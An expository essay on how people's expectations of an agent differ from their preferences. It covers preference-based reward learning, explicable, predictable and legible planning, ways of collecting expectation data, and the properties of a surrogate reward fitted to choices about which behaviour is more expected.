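# Learning which behaviour a person expects of an agent, and how it differs from learning which behaviour they prefer

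## Expecting a behaviour and preferring it

A person watching an agent, such as a household robot or a self-driving car, can say which behaviour they expect of it and which they would prefer. Researchers use the first kind of answer to build agents that do not surprise the people around them, and the second to teach an agent a task whose goal nobody has managed to write down. The two kinds of answer carry different information, even though both usually come as a choice between two behaviours and the same formula fits them. A designer who trains an agent on one kind as if it were the other can end up with the wrong behaviour.

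A cleaning robot can run at noon (behaviour A) or in the evening (behaviour B). The owner knows that noon is the factory setting, so they expect A with probability 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the chance that someone else in the house has changed the timer. But the owner works at home and takes calls at midday, so although they expect A, they would pick B over A with probability 0.8. The exceptions are evenings when they have guests.

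Expectation and preference can combine in four ways, and the same robot supplies an example of each:

| | Preferred | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The robot returns to its dock when the battery runs low | The robot runs at noon |
| **Not expected** | The robot runs in the evening | The robot starts up at three in the morning |

If an experimenter shows the owner only the docking run and the three o'clock run, the owner picks the docking run whether they are choosing the run they expect or the run they prefer. The experimenter can tell which question the owner answered only by using a comparison such as noon against evening.

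### Three senses of "expect"

The English verb "expect" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either predicting a behaviour or requiring it. Merriam-Webster lists "to consider probable or certain" as one sense and "to consider bound in duty or obligated" as another. The Britannica Dictionary illustrates the second with Nelson's 1805 signal that England expects every man to do his duty. A manager can expect an employee at nine because that is when they are required to arrive, and also expect them at twenty past because that is when they will probably arrive.

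"Expected" has a third sense in statistics, where an expected value is an average weighted by probability. Suppose the robot takes 20 minutes on half its runs and 60 on the other half. Its expected running time is 40 minutes, but nobody who knows the robot expects a run to take 40 minutes, because every run takes 20 or 60. Papers on the subject mix these senses. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) defines its problem in one sentence that uses both "the expected cumulative reward", an average, and "the expected policy under the human's model", a prediction. It is clearer to use "expectation" for the prediction, "normative expectation" for the demand, and "average return" for what textbooks call "expected return".

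Philosophers of social norms make a similar distinction in slightly different terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains, Cristina Bicchieri separates empirical expectations, beliefs that people will behave in a certain way, from normative expectations, beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. In this vocabulary, a person's own belief about what others ought to do is a personal normative belief. The entry also cites evidence that people's predictions about others can differ from their own attitudes. In one study, every landlord interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. People who give blood without pay tend to expect that others will give it only for money. These predictions are about people rather than machines, but they show that what someone predicts is a poor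 guide to what they want.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores each step. The state $s$ is the agent's current situation, such as a robot's position, the time and the battery level. The agent takes an action $a$ and the world moves to a new state $s'$. The dynamics, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability of each possible next state. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Behaviour" here means a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions produced when an agent follows a policy. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

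The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, and designers judge it by its average return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the statistical average. If the robot earns one point per room and cleans six rooms on half its runs but only two on the other half, when a chair blocks the hallway, its average undiscounted return is 4.

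One more quantity compares single actions. The advantage of an action is

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. Say that the robot would average 5 rooms instead of 4 if it began in the hallway, before anyone moves the chair. Beginning there has an advantage of 1. Once the policy always begins in the hallway, the average is 5 and the advantage of the same action is 0, although the action does exactly what it did before. Human feedback can shift in a similar way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that whether trainers reward or punish a decision depends on the learner's current policy, where much earlier work had assumed that it depends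 only on the behaviour they want to teach.

### From comparisons to scores

A designer can write the reward by hand (an engineered reward), but success at a task such as clearing a table is hard to define in terms of sensor readings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people's choices instead. Others had tried this on small problems, and Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to Atari games and simulated robots.

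The method has three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a neural network currently predicts. In the second, the software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is left out of the data. The third fits the network's reward estimate $\hat r$ to all the answers so far. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per answer, and a task took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

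The link between rewards and answers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the estimated rewards over a segment. Then the probability that the person picks the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2).$$

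The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference $d$. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap in their points. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) applies the same formula to the returns of whole trajectories, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it as the common way to connect preferences with rewards.

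To fit the scores, Christiano and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big),$$

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person picked the first segment and 0 if they picked the second, $\mu(2)$ is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie. For a single pair that comes up many times, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of answers that went to the first segment. So a probability $p$ turns into a score difference by solving the formula for $d$:

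$$d = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the cleaning robot example, the expectation has $p = 0.9$ in favour of noon, so A scores higher by $\ln 9 = 2.20$. The preference has $p = 0.8$ in favour of the evening, so B scores higher by $\ln 4 = 1.39$. A robot that maximises the first score runs at noon, and one that maximises the second runs in the evening. The formula has no term for which question the owner answered, so the designer cannot tell from the scores which one was asked. Mixing the two kinds of answer can also lead the robot to run at noon. Suppose a database holds equal numbers of both, split nine to one for noon on the expectation question and four to one for the evening on the preference question. Noon then gets 55 per cent of all answers and scores higher by 0.20, so the robot still interrupts the owner's calls.

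Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so 2.20 and 0 fit as well as 1.10 and −1.10. The size of the difference also depends on what the designer assumes about careless answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Under that assumption, a share of 0.8 for the evening implies a difference of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ instead of 1.39.

The 0.9 and 0.8 are also probabilities of different things. The 0.8 is how often the owner would choose B, while the 0.9 is how strongly the owner believes that A will happen. An owner who is 90 per cent sure of noon and answers carefully will say "noon" every time somebody asks which run is more expected, and a share of 100 per cent has no finite score difference. The 2.20 therefore describes the owner's belief, and answers to comparisons recover it only if they vary in proportion to that belief.

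### What each judgement rests on

A person's expectation follows from their model of the agent, which consists of the aim, abilities and surroundings they ascribe to it. People form such models of each other all the time. Kambhampati (2019), in *Synthesizing Explainable Behavior for Human-AI Collaboration*, notes that two people working on a task together each build an approximate model of the other's goals and capabilities, which psychologists call a theory of mind.

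*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) formalizes this for robots that plan their actions in advance. The robot plans with a model $\mathcal{M}_R$, which includes its goals, its beliefs about the state of the world, and what its actions do. The person has their own understanding of that model, $\mathcal{M}_R^H$, and expects the plan that is best according to it. If the two models differ, the robot's best plan can be worse under $\mathcal{M}_R^H$ than the plan the person expects, so it looks like a mistake to them. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) concludes that an agent can make the best decisions available to it and still fail to convince the person watching.

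Gong and Zhang give the example of a drone that an observer expects to fly more or less straight to its destination, as it would on a calm day. A strong wind, which the observer does not know about, makes the straight line impossible. The drone can take a wide curve, which is more efficient because it needs fewer sharp turns, or a zigzag that stays closer to the straight line. The observer is likely to find the zigzag more expected, because they judge the route by the dynamics they believe in and not by the true dynamics, which include the wind.

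A preference depends on the person's values and their beliefs about what each behaviour will lead to. The owner of the cleaning robot values quiet during calls and believes that the robot is loud. Neither the value nor the belief is evidence of what the timer will do. If the manufacturer notifies the owner that an update has moved the factory setting to the evening, the owner's expectation reverses but their preference doesn't change. Taking a job in an office across town may reverse the preference without affecting the expectation. Learning that the robot runs almost silently would also weaken the preference, because it changes the owner's beliefs about the consequences.

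Some of the formal work includes the person's own values in the expectation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the goals in $\mathcal{M}_R^H$ are those the person ascribes to the robot, but Gong and Zhang build the expected behaviour from the dynamics the person believes in and the person's own reward function. They say that personal preferences may be one reason this function differs from the engineered one. Taken literally, this means the owner expects an evening run because they like evening runs. This suits people who assume that a machine shares their aims, but not an owner who has read the factory settings.

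### Wanting and expecting in the planning literature

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018; published 2019), a survey of work on agents whose behaviour people can make sense of, addresses the difference directly. One of the properties it defines is explicability, which is how close a plan is to what an observer expects, given a goal that the observer knows. In one illustration, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and the observer expects it to go straight there. The robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall, so a detour is better for it, but the detour looks plainly worse to an observer who has not thought about the arm. The illustration concerns what is good for the robot, but an observer who learned about the arm would be unlikely to prefer the collision.

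They distinguished what a person wants an agent to do from what the person expects it to do. Preferences constrain planning when the agent is supposed to contribute to the person's utility, and expectations do so when the agent adapts its behaviour to the person's mental model of it. They called the distinction "rather subtle" and gave a case in which it is hard to apply, where a robot does not vacuum while elderly people in the house are asleep. The constraint may come from a preference, since the sleepers do not want the noise, or equally from an expectation, since people do not suppose that anybody designs a household robot to vacuum at odd hours.

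The case comes from *Grandpa Hates Robots* (Köckemann, Pecora and Karlsson, 2014), which describes planning a day's work for four robots in a house with twelve inhabitants. The robots had to respect nine household rules, some of them based on the inhabitants' preferences or characteristics. The planner could break seven of the rules at a "social cost", including the rule against working where someone is sleeping. It could not break the other two, which banned work where a light sleeper is asleep and robots in an occupied bathroom. The breakable rules look like preferences, and the absolute ones are closer to demands. None of the rules depends on what the inhabitants predict. Still, an observer who sees only a silent vacuum cleaner at night cannot tell whether it is silent because people prefer that or because they expect it. To find out, the observer would have to vary the facts, for instance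 by asking whether a household of sound sleepers would still object to vacuuming at night, or whether people would still be surprised by it if the robot were sold for night work.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggested that the distinction "might not make a difference algorithmically", because in either case the agent has to plan with its own model and the observer's model together, and find a plan that it can defend in both models. They also observed that in motion planning, where the task is to get from one place to another, there is often no distinction.

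The household planner partly supports them. When an inhabitant dislikes robots, the program either schedules the robot's visit before or after the time that person is in the room, or adds 5 points to the social cost of the plan. It would do the same if the inhabitant were merely surprised by robots. But a programmer wrote that planner's rules before the search started. An agent that has to learn from people's answers what they want or expect needs to know which of the two the answers are about, and Chakraborti and colleagues themselves doubted that people asked to label behaviour by what they expect would keep their preferences out of it.

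## How people's expectations of an agent are collected

Experimenters can learn what people expect of an agent by asking them to label its actions, choose the more expected of two behaviours, or predict its next move. These methods do not all measure the same thing, because people can make sense of behaviour they would never have predicted, and can sometimes predict exactly how an agent will continue behaviour that makes no sense to them.

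### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

To distinguish these cases, Chakraborti and colleagues define two properties besides explicability, which is how closely a plan matches what an observer expects. A plan is predictable if an observer who knows the agent's goal has little doubt about how the agent will continue. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can tell early which of several goals the agent is pursuing.

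They illustrate the terms with an agent that crosses a grid and cannot move backwards. In the legibility grid there are three possible goals. The first few steps of one route could lead to any of them, while the first step of the legible route shows which goal the agent is heading for. In the predictability grid the observer knows the goal, and several routes are explicable because they look equally good to the observer. After the first step of one of these routes, there is only one way to finish. After the first step of the others, there are two, and the observer cannot tell which one the agent will take, so those routes are explicable but unpredictable.

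The detour of the robot with the protruding arm shows the reverse. An observer who has not thought about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, but can easily predict the rest of the route once the robot has set off on it. Before then, the observer would predict the straight route. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines a similar predictability score, which rises as the number of possible ways to complete the plan falls.

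Research on robot arms uses the words a little differently. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that predictability and legibility can contradict each other, and their experiments bore this out. By "predictable" they mean motion that matches what an observer expects given the goal, which is close to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable. Suppose a robot hand reaches for a green object that stands beside a red one. People expect the hand to go straight to the green object, but on that path it could be heading for either. If the hand swings out to the side, away from the red object, they recognise the goal sooner, although they would not have expected the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting: nobody expects to open a friend's diary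 and find their most legible hand. They score a motion $\xi$ as

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]},$$

where $C[\xi]$ is the cost that the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of the path. Adding 0.7 to the cost cuts the score by about half. For legibility, they use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each goal is, given the part of the motion that the observer has seen.

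In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), novice users read a robot's goal more easily when it exaggerated its motion away from the expected path, but only up to a limit. Beyond that, the motion confused them and they became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

For these formulas, researchers supply the cost function themselves by assuming that people expect efficient motion, so nobody has to state an expectation. Dragan and Srinivasa say that a key challenge is finding the cost function each observer actually has in mind. For movement from one place to another, it is reasonable to guess that people expect short paths. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that guessing is harder for tasks with many different steps, where people's expectations can vary widely. For these tasks, researchers have tried to learn the expectations from people's answers.

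### Labelling each action with a task

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, assumed, following work in psychology, that people read a string of actions as a task. Someone who watches a robot reach, grip and lift thinks of it as picking up a cup. In their method, a person who knows the robot's goal watches it carry out a plan. After each action they mark which task the action seems to serve, or leave the label empty if they cannot see what it is for. They also mark which task they think comes next. The explicability score of a plan is the share of its actions that have a task label:

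$$\theta = \frac{\text{number of actions with a task label}}{\text{number of actions}}$$

The predictability score is roughly the share of steps at which the person's guess about the next task was right.

In their worked example, a rover on a grid of nine cells has to put a resource into a storage area and observe two locations. The available labels are "collect", "store" and "observe". The rover drives to a resource and loads it. The labeller labels both actions "collect" and guesses that the rover will store the resource next, because the storage area is close by. Instead, the rover drives towards one of the locations it has to observe. The labeller did not expect this but can explain it, so they label it "observe". The rover then drives straight back to where it came from, and the labeller leaves that action blank.

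Three of these four actions have a label, so the explicability score so far is 0.75, even though the labeller foresaw only two of them. The score depends on whether people can find a purpose for an action after they have seen it. Chakraborti and colleagues object that a person may be able to assign a task to each action in a plan without having expected the plan. They think the method mixes up explicability with predictability. The guesses about the next task are better evidence of what the labeller expected, and they give a much lower figure. The labeller guesses correctly before the rover sets off but doesn't guess correctly at any of the next four steps.

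Zhang and colleagues score unlabelled plans with a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels a whole sequence at once and takes neighbouring labels into account. Its inputs are the robot's actions and the state of the world after each one. They first tested it on labels generated by a program, which left an action blank if it brought the rover no closer to its public goal. The researchers also gave the rover extra places to visit that the program did not count as part of that goal. After the model was trained on 1,000 plans, its scores for new plans mostly fell between 50 and 150 per cent of the correct value, which is a wide range. The test involved no person's expectations, so it only shows how well the model can copy a labelling rule.

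The researchers then ran a study in which a robot built towers out of blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one case, the plan that took the least effort was to leave a heavy block where it stood and stack two light blocks on top of it, which took more actions than an onlooker would think necessary. The model had learned from hand-labelled plans for 23 problems, which the researchers expanded to about 15,000 examples by swapping the names of the blocks. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems, the least-effort plan and one from a planner that used the learned labels. They gave a task label to 77.8 per cent of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3 per cent in the others. On a scale of 1 to 10 for how comprehensible each plan was, they rated the least-effort plans 6.92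 on average and the others 9.65.

The only label available in this study was "building tower", so people were judging whether each action helped to build the tower. Zhang and colleagues found that the labels agreed fairly well with the ratings, and concluded that their measure captures how people interpret a plan. The agreement is good evidence that the labels measure comprehensibility, but it does not show that anybody expected the plans with high scores, because the ratings were also about comprehensibility.

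### Measuring the distance from an expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, compare a robot's plan with the plans people should expect. They write an explicit model of what people think the robot can do and what they think each action costs, and a planner uses this model to produce the expected plans. People then watch the robot's real plan and mark each action as explicable or not. The plan's score is the share of actions marked explicable. The researchers fit a regression that predicts this score from three distances between the real plan and the closest expected plan.

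The simplest is the action distance. If $A$ is the set of actions in the robot's plan and $A^*$ the set in the expected plan, then

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A \cap A^*|}{|A \cup A^*|},$$

which is 0 when the plans use the same actions and 1 when they have none in common. The causal link distance applies the same formula to links between actions, where one action brings about a condition that the next one needs. The state sequence distance compares the two plans step by step, and averages how much the states of the world differ.

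The action distance alone can miss differences in the order of actions. In the simulation, a car changes lanes by squeezing left three times in a row, and people expect it to turn on its indicator first. If it does so only after it has finished, its plan still contains the same actions as the expected plan, so the action distance is 0. The state sequence distance can capture the difference. If the state consists only of the car's position and whether its indicator is on, the two plans' states have nothing in common after each of the first three steps and are identical after the fourth, so the distance is 0.75.

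For the car study, 20 people with driving licences labelled 40 plans, with four people labelling each plan. The best regression method, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 54 per cent for ridge regression, which is linear. Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems, and in all 13 they scored the plans chosen for explicability higher than the most efficient plans. The second study used a robot that delivers drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. This study had only 40 labelled examples, and the random forest accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Nine people judged plans for eight new problems and again scored the explicable plans higher.

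These results show that distance from the written model predicts which actions people will mark as explicable, but they don't show whether the model describes what people predict. To build the model for the car, the researchers asked the same 20 people eight questions about what an autonomous car *should* do. All 20 agreed that it should signal before a lane change, and 16 agreed that it should keep to the centre of its lane when it is not changing lanes. A person can think a car should follow these rules without knowing whether it will. The answers are therefore normative expectations, and the model produces plans in which the car behaves as people think it should.

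The researchers also left out two questions on which people disagreed, so the model contains only majority views. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will be very useful to a robot that deals with one person, since people can expect very different things of the same task.

### Choosing the more expected of two behaviours

Gong and Zhang measure expectations more directly, by showing people pairs of trajectories and asking which one is more expected. They then fit a surrogate reward to the choices, so that more expected behaviour gets a higher score. This method doesn't require anyone to invent task labels or write down a model of what people believe. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) also use a surrogate reward to capture a user's expectations, in a scenario where a car has to merge.

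A choice between two behaviours shows only which one a person expects more. The observer of the drone in high wind expected it to fly nearly straight, so they expected neither the zigzag nor the wide curve. They may still choose the zigzag, and they would give the same answer if they had expected the drone to zigzag. An experimenter who needs to know whether a behaviour would surprise people has to include the behaviour they expect among the options, or ask separately how surprising each option is.

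People also see both behaviours before they answer, so they judge with hindsight. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the beginning of a plan can seem inexplicable until later actions make sense of it, or seem reasonable until later actions make it inexplicable. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The car's behaviour looks normal until the last action. So someone who judges the whole clip and someone who predicts each step may disagree about how expected the behaviour was.

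In their navigation experiments, Gong and Zhang generated the answers by computer, using versions of the true dynamics that they had altered to represent people's misunderstandings. Because no person answered, there was no risk of someone confusing what they expected with what they preferred, so those experiments test the learning method but not how people understand the question. They also ran a driving study with people. Descriptions of the aim have varied too. The abstract of *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, a workshop version of the work, describes trading off optimality with "human preferences" for the agent's behaviours.

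### Predicting the agent's next action

The most direct test is to stop the agent and ask people what it will do next. They can name an action themselves or pick the outcome they expect from several options. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed people examples of an agent's decisions and asked them to choose its action from a menu in nine new situations. One agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. The other chose drug treatments in an HIV simulator, with the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood markers disguised. The 147 participants received $1.50 each, plus up to $1 more depending on their performance.

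They predicted actions better than chance, but were wrong more often than right. In the HIV simulator they predicted between 33 and 45 per cent of actions correctly, depending on which examples they had seen, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On the grid they predicted 37 to 38 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

Lage and colleagues compared two explanations of how people arrive at such predictions. In imitation learning, a person assumes that the agent will do what it did in similar situations. In inverse reinforcement learning, they infer the agent's goal and then plan as the agent would. The researchers asked participants to explain in writing how they had decided, rather than fitting either model to their choices. In the HIV simulator, 78 per cent described looking for similar cases and only one person described reasoning from a goal. On the grid, 27 per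 cent described reasoning from a goal and 15 per cent described using similar cases, while the remaining explanations were too vague to classify. Participants who reasoned from a goal on the grid got 66 per cent right, compared with 27 per cent for those who relied on similar cases.

Most people in the HIV task apparently formed an expectation of the agent without ascribing any goal to it, which suggests that expectations do not always follow from an ascribed goal. Changing their beliefs about the agent's goal might not have changed their answers, although new examples of its behaviour would have.

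Prediction has a practical advantage over the other methods, because the agent's real action makes an answer right or wrong. Participants lose part of their bonus if they answer with what they would like to see. The disguised names probably also helped to keep preferences out of the answers, since people are unlikely to have strong wishes about an unknown drug for an unknown disease. The drawback is that someone who is 90 per cent certain of an action makes the same choice from the menu as someone who is only leaning towards it. An experimenter could ask for a probability instead.

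Researchers may also be able to estimate people's expectations without asking for them. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers people who have specified a reward function for an agent. A researcher who has a model of how these people believe the world works can use the reward function to estimate what behaviour they expect it to produce. In this case, the behaviour people expect will usually match the behaviour they prefer, because people write a reward function to get behaviour they want.

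### When an expectation is really a preference

Chakraborti and colleagues doubted that people keep their preferences out of such labels. They called the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Kulkarni and colleagues "noticeably susceptible" to this problem.

In the delivery robot example, the optimal plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but the plan the researchers counted as explicable was to make two trips so that the drink could not spill on the device. A domain expert wrote the model of people's expectations and penalized risky actions because they might damage the items. Plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices got the lowest scores. People who marked these actions as inexplicable would have given the same labels whether they thought no robot would do such a thing or simply thought it was a bad idea.

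Zhang and colleagues introduce their subject with a similar example, in which a robot has to darken a room and can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might be easiest for a robot that has trouble moving around, but they call the other two options "far more desirable". People would presumably also expect those options more, so the example doesn't distinguish what people prefer from what they expect.

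Neither the blocks study nor the car and delivery studies asked people which plan they preferred, so no one can estimate how much of a score comes from expectation rather than preference. This matters a great deal if the robot is supposed to learn what will surprise people, though it need not matter to a designer who only wants the robot to avoid plans that people object to.

### Asking both questions

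A better experiment would use the same pairs of behaviours to ask which one people expect and which one they would prefer. The experimenter could ask everyone both questions, reversing the order for half of them. This allows each person's two answers to be compared, but people may exaggerate the difference because they can tell that the experiment is about it. Asking each question to a separate group avoids this problem, but then the experimenter can compare only the groups' averages.

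The pairs have to include some for which the expected and preferred behaviours should differ. For the delivery robot, a pair comparing one trip with two would work if participants have a reason to expect the single trip. The experimenter can provide that reason by stating whose aim the robot serves. If the instructions leave this out, many people will assume that the robot serves them and will expect whatever they would like it to do. One group could read that the delivery company built the robot to make as few trips as possible, and another that the company built it to avoid spills. The first group should expect one trip and the second should expect two, while both should prefer two if they care about their laptops. If both groups give the same answers to the expectation question, they are probably not reporting what they expect the robot to do.

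The experimenter can even estimate how many people swap the questions. Suppose that in the group that read about saving trips, 90 per cent prefer two trips. In another group with the same instructions, the experimenter pays people for correct predictions, as Lage and colleagues did, and 10 per cent of them predict two trips. A third group answers the ordinary expectation question for a flat fee, and 30 per cent of them choose two trips. If a share $w$ of this last group answers with a preference and the rest with a real expectation, then

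$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1 - w) = 0.3,$$

which gives $w = 0.25$. A quarter of the people who were supposed to say what they expected said what they wanted. The calculation assumes that the people who swap the questions have the same preferences as everyone else, and that payment changes only which question people answer. Payment might also make them think harder about the instructions, in which case some of the difference would be due to carelessness. To check for this, the experimenter could pay a fourth group for correctly recalling what the robot was built to do, and then ask them the ordinary expectation question with no money riding on it.

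## What is learned from asking which behaviour is more expected

If people pick the behaviour they find more expected, as they are asked to, the surrogate reward that Gong and Zhang fit to these choices combines their beliefs about what the agent will do and about how the world will respond. Preference comparisons can lead to the same scores only under strict conditions.

### Deriving the surrogate reward

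Gong and Zhang start with the person's model of the agent. The person believes in dynamics $T_H$ and expects the agent to follow a policy $\pi_H$. To find how probable the person thinks a trajectory $\tau$ is, multiply the probability of its starting state, $\rho(s_0)$, by the probability of every action and of every response from the world:

$$p_H(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)$$

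Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it will head for the kitchen next, and a 0.8 probability that it will get over the door sill if it tries. The owner then gives the whole step a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Gong and Zhang look for a function $u$ that scores each step, such that the exponential of the total score is proportional to this probability:

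$$p_H(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t u(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For trajectories with the same starting state, the two expressions match if the score of each step is

$$u(s_t, a_t) = \log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The kitchen step scores $\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.9 = \ln 0.72 \approx -0.33$. Gong and Zhang consider it possible but impractical to learn the believed dynamics and the expected policy separately, and their agent needs only the sum.

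They learn $u$ by fitting it to people's answers with the same formula and cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used for preferences, with $u$ in place of the estimated reward. If two segments currently score −1 and −2, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person will pick the first as more expected. If the person does, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ and the software slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the person picks the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ and the software narrows the gap, adjusting the scores almost three times as strongly.

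In Gong and Zhang's program, $u$ is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The program picks pairs for which the current estimate is uncertain. Because $u$ changes as answers come in, the program recalculates the scores of the agent's stored experience after every update, so that the agent doesn't train on outdated scores.

As with the owner's belief about noon runs, fitting scores to the answers recovers these log probabilities only if people pick each segment in proportion to how likely they believe it is. If they pick the likelier segment more often than that, the scores still rank the segments correctly, but the gaps between them are too wide.

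### What the two terms measure

Suppose that the robot's battery is low. The owner is 95 per cent sure that it will head for its dock, and otherwise it will keep cleaning. Whatever it tries to do, they think it has a 5 per cent chance of getting stuck on the rug. The surrogate reward for the four possible steps is:

| | Crosses the rug (0.95) | Gets stuck (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads for the dock (0.95)** | −0.10 | −3.05 |
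| **Keeps cleaning (0.05)** | −3.05 | −5.99 |

An event that the person thought 5 per cent likely lowers the score by 3.0 points, because $\ln 0.05 = -3.0$. The reduction is the same whether the robot chose the event or the world produced it. A robot that sensibly heads for the dock and gets stuck therefore scores as badly as one that ignores its battery and crosses the rug without trouble.

Gong and Zhang want both kinds of surprise to count. Their agent has an incentive to avoid situations where its policy differs from what the person expects, and situations where the world does not behave as the person believes it does. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid startling anyone, but it is a poor way to judge the robot's decisions, since the robot could not have known that it would get stuck.

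Welcome surprises lower the robot's score as much as unwelcome ones. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has left the bedroom door open, and the robot finds it open and cleans an extra room, it loses 3.0 points. An owner asked which clip they preferred would probably choose the one with the extra room.

Gong and Zhang assume that the person can observe both the agent's actions and the resulting states, and they note that if some of this is hidden, only the observable part should count. A designer who cares only about the agent's choices could therefore end each clip before the outcome is visible. With one-step clips, that would leave only the $\log \pi_H$ term.

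### Whether the surrogate reward is unique

Gong and Zhang claim in Proposition 1 that exactly one function $u$ reproduces the probabilities that the person gives to trajectories. To prove it, they allow the total score of a trajectory to differ from its log probability by a constant $C$. Applied to one-step trajectories, this means that the score of each step includes $C$. The scores in a three-step trajectory then add up to $3C$ more than its log probability, but the condition allows a difference of only $C$, so $C$ must be zero.

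The proof works because it uses trajectories of different lengths. If both clips in every pair have ten steps, adding 1 to the score of each step adds 10 to both totals, and the formula predicts the same answers as before. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why this matters for rewards learned from preferences. An agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal, so its best policy is to get there as fast as possible. If it gains a point per step instead, its best policy is to avoid the goal. The two reward functions differ only by a constant at each step, so comparisons of equal-length clips cannot distinguish them.

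A designer could determine the constant by showing people clips of different lengths, but asking which of those clips is more expected would be odd. A clip with an extra step can never be more probable than the same clip without it, so a person who reasoned correctly would always choose the shorter one. But many people would probably ignore the difference in length.

Gong and Zhang recognise that finding the unique function would require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which is not feasible, so in practice they "simply normalize the learned rewards". Christiano and colleagues also normalised their rewards, to an average of zero and a constant spread. But normalising can change what the agent should do. Suppose the average step scores −0.5 and a well-expected one scores −0.1. After subtracting the average, the well-expected step scores +0.4. Ten extra laps of the living room, each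 a single well-expected step, would have lowered the robot's total by 1 but now raise it by 4, so the robot gains by delaying its return to the dock. In Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks, the engineered reward subtracts a point per step, which works against this incentive to delay.

There is also a difficulty with the next state. The term $\log T_H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ depends on where the agent ends up, but Gong and Zhang's network receives only the state and the action. It has to give a step onto the rug the same score whether the robot crosses or gets stuck. If the robot really does get stuck 5 per cent of the time, as the owner believes, the fitted score will be close to the average of the two:

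$$0.95 \ln 0.95 + 0.05 \ln 0.05 = -0.20$$

The formula then predicts that the owner is equally likely to pick a clip of the robot crossing and a clip of it getting stuck, but the owner's actual beliefs imply odds of 19 to 1.

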